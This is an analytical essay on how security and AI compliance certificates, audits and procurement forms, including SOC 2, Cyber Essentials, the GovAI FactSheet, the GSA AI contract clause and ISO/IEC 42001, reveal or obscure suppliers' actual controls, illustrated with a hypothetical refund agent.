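The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 in 2011. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), a company's own managers describe its system and controls and sign a statement that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. A licensed accountant then examines the evidence and gives an opinion on both points. The managers make most of the decisions about what the report covers.

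| Decision | Who makes it | What the returns company could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Which services to cover | The company | Its order system, but not the new refund agent |
| Which of five categories to cover | The company, except that security is compulsory | Security alone |
| Whether to cover one date or a period | The company | A single date |
| Whether to include its own suppliers' controls | The company | To leave out the firm that runs the AI model |
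| Which accountant to hire | The company | The cheapest one its customers will accept |
| Whether the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria | The accountant | Nothing |

The five categories are security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. Only security has to appear in every report, according to *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* by the accounting firm Crowe. Processing integrity covers whether a system does its work completely and accurately, so it is the natural category for testing whether the agent pays the right refunds. The company could leave this category out and still truthfully tell shops that it has a SOC 2 report.

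The result also depends on what the company promised. According to AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), the accountant uses AICPA's criteria to judge whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company met its service commitments. If the company never promised to treat shoppers' claims fairly, the accountant has no such promise to check.

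Managers have good reasons to make these choices themselves, since a payroll firm and a returns agent face different risks. The report also describes its scope, so a careful reader can find the gaps. But AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports to readers who know enough about the system to understand them, and most other people see only a badge on a website. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki objects to these badges because they imply that every company went through the same examination. She says SOC 2 is not a certification, although it offers the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

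How much a reader can learn from a SOC 2 report depends heavily on its type. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls in place on a single date would meet the criteria if they operated as designed. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they did operate that way over a period, which the supplier's managers choose. When SOC 2 began, there was no generally accepted minimum period.

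At the returns company, a Type 1 report could confirm that the system asks a manager to approve refunds of $1,000 or more. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might pick 25 of the roughly 9,000 large refunds from six months and check that each has an approval. If 10% of the large refunds lacked approval, the sample would include at least one unapproved refund about 93% of the time. If 1% lacked approval, the chance would be about 22%. A Type 2 report is therefore good evidence that staff did not widely ignore a control, but it can easily miss occasional lapses.

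The accountant's client is the company being examined. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) sets out AICPA's ethical rules, which require the accountant to stay independent and to set the fee by professional judgment. But a client who dislikes a strict examination can still hire another accountant the next year. Anderson saw the same conflict of interest in Common Criteria evaluations.

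### From SAS 70 to SOC 2

Cloud companies advertised accountants' reports as proof of security before SOC 2 existed. They used SAS 70, an American auditing standard from 1992 with a narrower purpose, which was to help a company's auditor judge whether weak controls at a supplier, such as a payroll firm, could cause errors in the company's accounts. Suppliers set their own control objectives, so two SAS 70 reports might have little in common.

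Buyers nevertheless came to treat SAS 70 reports as evidence of security. One consultant knew of companies that collected the reports from possible suppliers and never read them, according to TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on SAS 70 and Other Standards* (2006). Suppliers also found that customers asked for SAS 70 instead of more detailed governance standards.

In 2010, Gartner analyst Jay Heiser complained that many cloud providers treated SAS 70 "as if it were a form of certification, which it is not" (Enterprise Systems Journal, 2010). He also said it was misleading to claim that SAS 70 covered security, privacy and continuity. Gartner blamed customers and accountants as well as suppliers (Firstpost, *SAS 70 Is Not Proof Of Security, Continuity, Privacy Compliance*, 2017).

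Within weeks of Gartner's report, customers were asking suppliers which "controls standard" lay behind their SAS 70 audits. This puzzled some accountants, and one criticised the report in the Accounting Today article *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion*. This is a small sign that buyers can learn to ask more of suppliers, though these buyers seem to have needed a well-known research firm to prompt them.

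SOC 2 corrected the mismatch that Gartner had complained about. Accountants now judge security controls against common criteria instead of objectives that each supplier wrote for itself. But AICPA still lets suppliers describe their own systems, set the scope and choose the accountant.

### What compliance software can and can't do

Demand for SOC 2 reports created a market for software that helps companies get them. Scytale, which sells such software, advertised on billboards and an LED truck during New York's Tech Week in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*). The advertisements told start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it. They made the enabling claim to sales teams, with a signed contract as the benefit.

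The software connects to a company's cloud accounts, collects their settings and displays them on a dashboard. It also reminds staff to accept policies and complete background checks. Auditors can retrieve the records directly, so clients no longer have to send dozens of screenshots.

In *AICPA FAQs on SOC 2 Automation Tools*, Pierce (2022), an auditor who has completed more than 800 SOC examinations, says these benefits come with risks. The tool may show old data after a connection breaks, or it may be connected to the wrong systems. A standard list of risks may omit the ones that matter in an unusual business. An auditor who receives a spreadsheet from the tool may not know whether anyone has edited it. Some customers never fix the gaps the tool finds.

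The accounting firm AAFCPAs warns in *SOC Reports* (2026) that "automation organizes but doesn't validate." At the returns company, software could confirm every hour that the refund limit is in place, but a person would have to judge whether the limit is sensible and whether managers read the cases they approve. A low flat fee may not cover the time that takes.

Dozens of companies now sell these tools, and some promise results in weeks or even hours. *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) reported auditors' complaints about them. Most of the vendors can't sign the reports because they aren't accounting firms, so some have built networks of firms that can. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, described reports so alike that any five differed only in the client's logo.

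O'Brien's firm competes with the cheaper auditors, and mid-sized accounting firms are under intense pressure to cut fees, so these critics have something to gain. Vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. *SOC 2 reports reimagined*, a defence of the tools in Accounting Today, predicts that audits will keep getting "easier, faster, and cheaper" and criticises auditors who shun the tools to preserve the work's reputation for being hard.

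The vendors' networks could still make the conflict of interest worse. A client that dislikes a strict examination can take away only its own fee, while a software company that sends an accountant hundreds of clients can take away most of the accountant's income. AICPA's ethics guidance lists this dependence as a threat to independence, along with vendor-set deadlines and packages in which the vendor fixes the price of the examination.

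### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023 by the MIT dropouts Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, marketed its compliance software as fast. Investors had valued the company at $300 million before an anonymous writer, who claimed to work for one of its customers, accused it of fraud in March 2026. The writer, DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote auditors' conclusions itself and that accounting firms signed them without a real examination.

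DeepDelver also alleged that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place. Customers could supposedly publish a web page listing their security measures before doing any work on them. By this account, a salesperson promised that compliance would take ten hours of work, and cut the price from $15,000 to $6,000 once the customer mentioned a competitor.

The accusation drew on a leaked spreadsheet covering hundreds of audit reports. According to *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research company IANS, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports allegedly used nearly identical wording, including the same grammatical errors. All 259 Type 2 reports allegedly contained identical auditor's conclusions, down to a missing word in one sentence. The accountant Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, adds DeepDelver's claim that 321 of 322 customers'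 public security pages listed identical controls.

Identical wording is weak evidence of fraud, because accountants use standard language in their opinions. Identical controls are harder to explain if the customers sell different products, although many start-ups rely on the same cloud services and may need similar protection. The most serious allegation is DeepDelver's claim that some conclusions existed before the period they covered had ended. No honest test could show that a control had worked on days still to come. The dates on the draft files could help to settle whether this happened.

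Delve denied the allegations. It said it doesn't issue reports, independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, customers can choose their own auditors, and its documents were standard templates. On 3 April the founders blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They also accused the writer of inventing claims and taking data out of context.

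A day later, Kaushik was more apologetic and admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The company said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network and offering customers free new audits and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several customers had already announced they were moving to competitors.

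Sources other than the anonymous writer now support some of the facts. Delve has accepted that some audit firms in its network weren't good enough. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, asked it to leave because trust had broken down. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed this, Hills reports in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. AICPA says on its ethics page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor, and it announces no finding there. An apology and an investor's loss of trust would be expected after either fraud or careless growth, so they do not establish that Delve fabricated evidence or wrote auditors' conclusions.

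AICPA members already review each other's work, and the AICPA now advises reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to judge by. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) reports that reviewers who see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may now compare about five files. Reports that repeat the same risk assessments and tests for different clients violate the profession's standards.

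A reviewer who reads only one of a firm's reports can't detect copying. If half of the firm's reports came from one template, a random sample of five would include at least two of them about 81% of the time. If only a tenth did, the chance would be about 8%. Comparing five reports should therefore catch firms that copy routinely but will often miss those that copy occasionally.

Peer review also doesn't cover people who sign reports without being licensed or enrolled in it. Oliver questions who is responsible for supervising reports on private companies, since AICPA, the state accountancy boards and the securities regulator each cover only part of the field. Stronger supervision might not be enough either. Oliver makes the comparison with BF Borgers, an accounting firm that audited public companies. The securities regulator eventually charged it with fabricating audit documents in work that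 affected more than 1,500 filings. Pawlicki says most companies hire credible accountants for SOC 2. That is plausible, but Pawlicki gives no figure, and a shop holding a single report has little way to tell whether a credible accountant signed it.

### accessiBe

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did act in another case of quick compliance. accessiBe sold a website add-on that used AI to adjust pages for disabled visitors, and website owners bought it partly to avoid lawsuits under American disability law. In January 2025 the FTC accused the company of falsely claiming that the add-on could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual technical standard. The FTC alleged that the add-on failed on basic parts of a page, such as menus, headings, tables and images, and that accessiBe had passed off reviews by people with ties to the company as independent opinions.

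The FTC finalized the settlement in April 2025. accessiBe agreed to pay $1 million and to stop making the claim unless it has evidence. Because the company settled, no judge ruled on the allegations.

If the FTC was right, the case fits the selection argument well. The website owner gets a product that seems to remove a legal risk, but a blind visitor still can't use the menu. The FTC had an advantage over a SOC 2 reader, because anyone could open a customer's website with a screen reader, which reads pages aloud, and compare the result with a published standard. An investigator would need the returns company's internal records to check its approvals.

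### Privacy seals, hospitals and factories

Judging how certificates perform on average requires data on many suppliers, not just scandals. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman studied the well-known privacy seals that TRUSTe sold to websites. Using a sample of more than 500,000 sites, he compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

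In Edelman's study, a shopper who preferred sites with a privacy seal would have run about twice the risk. The gap between certified and uncertified sites remained among complex commercial sites, which are the most likely to want a seal. Edelman's explanation is that an honest site with a good name has less need of a seal, so a lenient certifier attracts the sites that need one most. This doesn't show that the seal made any site worse, and nearly 95% of the certified sites were fine.

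TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor also checked different things. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked mainly for spam and harmful software, so a site could have kept its privacy promises and still failed SiteAdvisor's tests. But TRUSTe does seem to have been lax. In 2014 it settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it had promised. Other seals can do better, since Edelman found that sites with a privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average.

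Corey Angst and colleagues studied security technology rather than seals in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). They tested whether the technology worked less well in hospitals that had adopted it for appearances, a form of symbolic compliance. They combined records on more than 5,000 American hospitals with records of 938 data breaches from 2005 to 2013. Nobody had recorded the hospitals' motives, so they used a statistical model to divide the hospitals into two groups, based on patterns in their breach risk and on characteristics such as size, age and ownership.

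At the hospitals studied, more security technology was not by itself associated with fewer breaches. The technology was less effective at hospitals classed as symbolic adopters than at the others, where its benefits took time to appear. The symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older and run for profit. A buyer who counts a supplier's security products may therefore learn little about the supplier's chance of a breach.

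The study's weak point is how it labels hospitals. A small hospital may have more breaches because it can't afford security specialists, even if its managers are sincere. Breaches were also rare, at about one per hospital every 48 years. The results are consistent with symbolic compliance, but researchers would have to observe how staff use the technology to confirm it.

The best evidence on auditors comes from Gujarat, India, where the state required some polluting plants to have a yearly audit by a private firm that the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes an experiment in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, picked at random.

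The researchers randomly assigned auditors to plants in the experimental group, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and sent engineers to repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for smoke and dust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely. Plants under the new arrangement also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is modest compared with the differences between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported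 more truthfully only under the new one, which suggests that incentives made the difference.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from pay or repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to check than governance, because an engineer can measure what leaves a chimney, while two accountants may reasonably disagree about whether a company has chosen the right controls. Finally, the factories knew that a regulator could punish them for a bad reading, whereas a software company with a critical SOC 2 report may only lose some sales.

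Even so, the experiment suggests a practical reform. Large buyers could pay into a fund that assigns accountants to suppliers at random and repeats some of their tests. American insurers made a similar arrangement in 1894, when fear of fires from electric light bulbs led them to set up what is now Underwriters Laboratories. Anderson, in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), considers the incentives of such laboratories "somewhat aligned" with safety, because insurers pay for much of the damage. But he notes that the laboratories also earn much of their income from testing fees. American laboratories seem reluctant to withdraw a lock's certificate when burglars find better ways to open it.

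### Raising the minimum

The best argument for compliance certificates is that they push suppliers, especially small ones, to improve their security, even if they are bad at showing which suppliers are safer. A start-up with ten employees may have unencrypted laptops, untested backups and former staff who can still log in. When a large customer demands a SOC 2 report, the start-up has to fix these problems or find an accountant who will overlook them. The fixes are baseline controls, meaning cheap, common measures that most organisations could adopt. Closing a former employee's account is just as effective when the company does it only to win a sale.

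This argument requires only that most of the controls are real and that attackers often exploit basic lapses. It holds even if buyers don't read the reports and founders don't care about security. Suppose a certificate and the work behind it cost $30,000 a year and a breach would cost $1 million. The certificate pays for itself, even without extra sales, if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by three percentage points. If half of holders only pretended to do the work, the other half would need a reduction of six points for the scheme to break even. The calculation is less favourable if the company would otherwise have spent the money on something better, such as testing its agent.

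The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is a good test of the argument because it consists almost entirely of baseline controls. The scheme, which the government launched in 2014, requires firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on who can use which systems, and malware protection. For the basic certificate, an organisation fills in a questionnaire, a senior person confirms the answers and an outside assessor reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems.

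British officials often cite insurance data in which organisations certified under the scheme make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without the certificate. But organisations choose whether to join, and those that do may have been more careful to begin with. Measuring the scheme's own effect would require knowing how many claims they would have made without it.

| Claims joiners would have made without the scheme | Claims they made | Reduction due to the scheme |
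|---|---|---|
| 100 (no more careful than others) | 8 | 92% |
| 50 | 8 | 84% |
| 20 | 8 | 60% |
| 10 | 8 | 20% |
| 8 | 8 | 0% |

An over-representation of careful organisations could explain the whole gap only if those that joined were already 12.5 times less likely to claim than the rest, which seems extreme. The insurance could also distort the figure, because British organisations with a turnover below £20 million can get cyber cover with the certificate. Some may be too small to be attacked often, or may forget that they have the cover. If the comparison is with companies that bought insurance because they were worried, part of the gap doesn't reflect better security.

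In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), José Such and colleagues at Lancaster University avoided the problem of who joins by testing the Cyber Essentials controls directly. They took 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools, and assessed whether the controls would protect networks like those of small companies. The controls dealt with more than 99% of the weaknesses, at least partly. This result assumes that companies apply the controls properly, and it covers only the type of attack the scheme's designers had in mind.

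St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required Cyber Essentials Plus at the more than 2,000 advice businesses in its network and later reported about 80% fewer security incidents. Because certification was compulsory, the fall can't be due to careful businesses choosing to join. However, there was no comparison group, and the company may have improved its security in other ways at the same time. Together with the Lancaster tests, this result suggests that certification likely has a large real effect, even if 92% is too high.

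The reason certified companies make fewer insurance claims matters less to a shop choosing a supplier than to a government considering making Cyber Essentials compulsory. If careful companies get certified and careless ones don't, the certificate helps the shop choose a safer supplier even if it doesn't improve any company's security. With TRUSTe, careless companies were the ones more likely to join. If every company had to be certified, the certificate would no longer help distinguish careful companies from careless ones, and its only value would be any improvement in their security.

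A Cyber Essentials certificate gives the shop good reason to expect fewer break-ins at the returns company, but almost no reason to expect fewer wrong refunds. A fraudster who talks the refund agent into paying for shoes that arrived safely doesn't need to get past a firewall or exploit an old version of Windows.

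## What procurement forms and consultancy frameworks ask for

A buyer worried about wrong refunds usually has to ask suppliers about them directly, because common security certificates rarely cover them. Large buyers do this with a form that every supplier fills in. They use the answers to choose between suppliers, and the questions also influence what suppliers build next.

### How a goal becomes a feature

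Suppose a city is considering using the returns company's agent to refund fees for cancelled swimming lessons. Its officials want every resident with a valid claim to get the money. The purchasing office has to compare eight bids and defend its choice to the seven losing bidders, so it needs a question with a clear answer. It turns the goal of treating residents fairly into "Does the system monitor refusals for unfair patterns?" and gives five points for yes and none for no.

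The returns company has no such monitoring, so its sales staff answer no and report a missing feature to the engineers. If 40 buyers a year ask the same question, each contract earns $10,000, and a no lowers the chance of winning by five percentage points, the missing feature costs the company $20,000 a year. The engineers build a page of charts for $15,000, and the company answers yes on the next form, whether or not anyone looks at the charts. An engineer who wants to spend the same amount on cutting wrongful refusals from 4% of valid claims to 1% can't point to any lost sales to justify it.

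The city could have asked for a test result. It could give each agent 500 old claims known to be valid, mixed with some false ones so that an agent can't pass by paying everyone. An agent that wrongly refuses 1% of valid claims would turn down about five of the 500, and one that refuses 4% would turn down about 20. If the city allowed up to ten wrongful refusals, it would misjudge either agent only about 1% of the time. The engineer's proposal would then win sales. But a yes-or-no question takes a minute to write, while for this test someone at the city would have to collect the claims, remove personal details and run it eight times.

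Yes-or-no questions work well for some controls. Engineers would also receive "Can we set a maximum refund that the agent cannot exceed?" as a feature request, and it would be a good feature. Such questions work badly when the buyer cares about an outcome but the form mentions only a tool.

### The GovAI FactSheet

Open questions might avoid this problem, since a supplier can't answer them with a tick. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines one such form, the AI FactSheet, which more than 300 public bodies use. It was created by the GovAI Coalition, which American state and local governments set up in 2023 to share tools for governing AI. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. Suppliers have to complete one to join the coalition, which keeps a public registry of the forms.

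The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from government. Two researchers used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, to score the forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information).

Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score for intended use, while 22 got the lowest score for training data. One supplier said it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. No form got the top score for performance. Twenty-one forms reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no figure for it. The paper counts 22 forms with the lowest score for evaluation and doesn't explain the difference, though one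 form may have given a result too vague to score higher. On either count, more than half the forms gave buyers no usable result.

The figures that suppliers did give were hard to interpret. One supplier reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer would also need to know which cases it used and what it counted as correct. For example, if 90% of the claims in a refund test were valid, an agent that paid every claim would score 90%. None of the reported tests used public data that would let an outsider repeat them.

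Suppliers had good reasons to treat the form as marketing. The registry is a searchable marketplace where a city official may first hear of a product, and one supplier wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Several suppliers held back methods they thought gave them an edge, because competitors can read the registry too and public records laws may expose even what a supplier sends privately. Others couldn't describe their training data because they had built their products on another company's model. One official wanted to know how the AI solved the problem but had no interest in the programming.

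These results partly fit the selection argument, since suppliers disclosed what was easy to provide and made them look good. But the form already included a question about performance results, so better questions alone wouldn't have been enough. Suppliers that omitted these results seem to have faced few consequences. It is also unclear from the forms whether they had run no tests, had run them and disliked the results, or had good results that they wanted to keep from competitors.

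The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues don't give the coalition's reasons, but checking the answers would clearly be harder. Verifying a claim of 90% accuracy, for example, takes technical skill and the test data, which the supplier has kept. But a supplier can pass the coalition's review by writing something agreeable in every box. The researchers advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the forms alone.

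They still find the form useful for starting a conversation. One supplier wrote that it manages algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". This is poor evidence that the product is fair, but a city can follow up by asking how often the reviewers overrule the system. One official described a supplier that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it.

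The evidence for this benefit is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It comes from interviews with people who had chosen to take part in the coalition, where the researchers also volunteered. The researchers did not follow later purchases to see whether the conversations led to better systems. The gaps are probably larger than they appear, because suppliers that join a transparency project are likely to be more open than others. The two uses of the form also conflict. Publishing it helps small towns that can't afford their own investigations, but discourages the frank answers that a useful conversation needs. A short public form with confidential follow-up questions might serve both uses where public records laws allow it.

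### A federal contract clause and a maturity model

The US federal government buys enough AI to impose requirements on vendors. OMB's memo M-25-22, which covers buying AI and accompanies Vought's memo on using it, tells agencies to include contract terms on performance validation and testing before award, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. According to another JD Supra article, contracts must also let agencies monitor a system's performance and risks after award.

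The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies, added its own contract clause, effective 19 October 2026. It covers chatbots, AI agents and other products built on large language models, and its main purpose is to protect government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (the law firm Wiley, 2026) describe its main terms.

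Companies more often get their lists from consultancies, in the form of a maturity model, which scores a company's practices and lists what to add to reach the next level. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) uses a model with four levels and five dimensions: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and controls for AI agents. An earlier version had 21 subdimensions. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* gives three examples of practices that the average organisation was still putting in place. The table sorts those three examples and ten terms of the GSA clause.

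| | Maturity model (examples) | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Data quality guidelines; incident response plans | Statements from subcontractors; records of checks on subcontractors; terms passed on to subcontractors; notice of serious violations within 72 hours; notice of changes for the worse within seven days; guidance on setting up the product |
| Tools | Key risk indicators | Technical features needed to comply |
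| Test results | None | The government's own automated assessments |
| Powers to stop | None | Suspending use at any time; ending the contract for cause |
| **Total** | **3** | **10** |

Six of the ten GSA terms produce documents, but the exact share means little, since counting the three terms about subcontractors as one would make it four of eight. The rows also omit at least two duties, which are to make reasonable efforts to ensure the model is accurate and to limit which service providers can see government data. The division of labour is more informative than the share. Suppliers owe mostly paperwork, while the government keeps the testing and the power to stop for itself.

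None of McKinsey's three examples is a test result or the authority to stop a system. But three examples can't represent all 21 subdimensions, and an incident response plan may well name someone who can switch a system off.

A count also can't show how much each item matters. The right to suspend a model could prevent more harm than all six documents, or none if officials never use it because their staff have come to depend on the chatbot. It also can't replace a test before purchase, because it applies only once the government is using the product.

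Some of the documents may lead suppliers to test their models. Suppliers must tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or makes its answers less truthful. A careful supplier will start testing each new version so that it knows when to report, but a careless one might avoid testing because it can't report a decline it hasn't noticed. The government's right to run its own assessments should discourage this, if agencies have the staff to run them.

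Suppliers had a say in the clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, asked for a phased start and lighter compliance burdens. Some drafting changes clearly helped suppliers. The June draft exempted trade secrets from documentation duties, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), and the final clause caps what a supplier owes for removing a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the order.

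The power to suspend grew, although it should have shrunk as well if suppliers mainly wanted to avoid being stopped. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the supplier had dealt with the model's performance problems, and the final clause has no such limit. One possible reason for the growth is that suppliers pay for documents on every contract, while a right to suspend costs them nothing until an official uses it.

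### What a maturity score measures

McKinsey uses its maturity model to support the claim that governance enables innovation. It surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Those investing at least $25 million in responsible AI had higher maturity scores and were far more likely to see AI substantially affect their profits. McKinsey concludes that this spending is "not a tax on innovation". But companies that can spend that much are presumably large, so the comparison has the same weakness as Databricks' twelvefold figure.

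Organisations that gave someone clear responsibility for responsible AI scored 2.6 on average, against 1.8 for those that did not. This finding may be partly circular because governance is one of the five dimensions in the score. Appointing someone probably raises the score even if that person achieves nothing.

It is unclear whether a higher score means less harm. The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, while the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at about 8%. Growing use of AI could have cancelled out a real improvement, and companies with better monitoring may notice more incidents. In the earlier survey, 42% of companies that had invested in responsible AI reported better efficiency and lower costs, while 22% reported fewer AI incidents. Most companies probably had few incidents to reduce, so the lower figure may not show that safety came last, as critics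 of the enabling claim might expect.

One result does favour the weak form of the claim. Nearly two-thirds of McKinsey's respondents named security and risk concerns as the main barrier to using AI agents at full scale. Some of them may be holding back deployments they would go ahead with if they had a good control.

*The Six Levels of AI Maturity* (Sanders, 2026), a vendor's maturity model, asks whether a company's governance programme is "a tailwind for innovation, or a manual speed bump". If the answer affects the score, a company could move up a level by dropping a slow manual review that was catching faults.

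### ISO/IEC 42001

Kuehnert and colleagues found that government buyers often rely on certificates when a form tells them too little. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The certification body DQS describes it as the first certifiable standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation handles its AI risks. An independent auditor assesses the system in two stages, issues a certificate if it meets the standard, and rechecks it periodically.

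The certificate therefore covers the way an organisation works. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which addresses the safety of individual systems. At the returns company, an auditor could confirm that someone assesses the risk of wrongful refusals and that managers review the assessment. If the managers followed the procedure and decided that refusing 4% of valid claims was acceptable, the company could presumably still get its certificate.

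As with SOC 2, the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be narrow. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification and Accreditation*, by the training company Readynez, warns that a certificate for a small advisory service gives no assurance about the supplier's other AI products. It adds that some certifiers may offer audits without accreditation, meaning that no outside body has approved them to certify against this standard. A newer standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, sets requirements for certifiers' competence and impartiality. A city that receives a certificate should read the scope statement and ask who accredited the certifier.

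Certifiers sometimes claim more for a certificate than the standard supports. BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. Yet in a brochure, BSI (2025) tells companies that the certificate signals to the market that they follow "the highest standards of ethical and responsible AI use". A company with orderly procedures can still sell a poor product. But the procedures may still do some good, because a company that must assess the risk of wrongful refusals might discover that it has never measured them.

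### The 67% figure

Companies have more reason to pay for certificates and governance software if they believe buyers insist on proof. Sanders says 67% of enterprise buyers now require it, and credits the figure to "market research shared in the Gartner Market Guide for AI Governance". It's unclear from this whether Gartner surveyed the buyers or repeated somebody else's survey. Sanders doesn't give the number of buyers, the date or the question they answered. Gartner sells its research to subscribers, so most people who come across the figure can't easily check it.

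Sanders attributes the figures for faster sales and higher win rates to a "2026 ROI framework", apparently the playbook that Credo AI offers for download in the same article.

The wording of the survey question matters because a buyer can "require" proof without acting on the answer. Sanders calls the proof "non-negotiable", which implies that buyers reject suppliers that lack it. If 67% of buyers ask for proof but only one in ten of them has ever rejected a supplier over it, fewer than 7% of all buyers enforce the requirement. The GovAI Coalition required suppliers to complete its FactSheet, but more than half of the forms contained no performance results. A better survey would ask buyers when they last rejected a supplier for lack of proof, and whether a written policy would have been enough.

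## Which controls cloud suppliers built, charged for or put off

Buyers of cloud computing, like buyers of AI, rent systems they can't inspect, but they have done so for much longer. Several failures have led investigators and reporters to uncover decisions that suppliers normally keep private.

### Who secures what

Cloud suppliers divide security duties with their customers, which they call shared responsibility. The supplier protects the buildings, the machines and the software that keeps customers separate from one another, while the customer looks after its own data, accounts and settings. The exact division depends on the service.

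| Task | Rented server | Rented email service |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding the data centre | Supplier | Supplier |
| Updating the operating system | Customer | Supplier |
| Deciding who has an account | Customer | Customer |
| Requiring a second login factor | Customer | Customer, unless the supplier insists |
| Recording who opened what | Mostly the customer | Supplier, sometimes for an extra fee |
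| Reading those records | Customer | Customer |

Suppose the returns company keeps shoppers' photographs in rented storage. The supplier is at fault if a thief carries a disk out of the data centre, but the company is at fault if one of its engineers makes the photographs public by mistake, even if the supplier's settings page is confusing.

The split also determines who pays. The supplier spreads the cost of its own controls over all its customers through the basic price, while each customer has to buy or set up the rest, often from the same supplier. If 10,000 customers each spend two hours fixing a risky setting, at $50 an hour, the total cost to them is $1 million. The supplier could fix it for everyone for $200,000, but the customers would get the savings. The supplier has a commercial reason to do so only if it can charge for the change, win customers with it or avoid some loss of its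 own.

### A log that cost extra

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government began reading email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government until the Trump administration disbanded it.

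When someone logs in to such a service, the supplier issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail system admits anyone whose token has a valid signature. The hackers had somehow obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the mail system for organisations accept it too, so the hackers could get into almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

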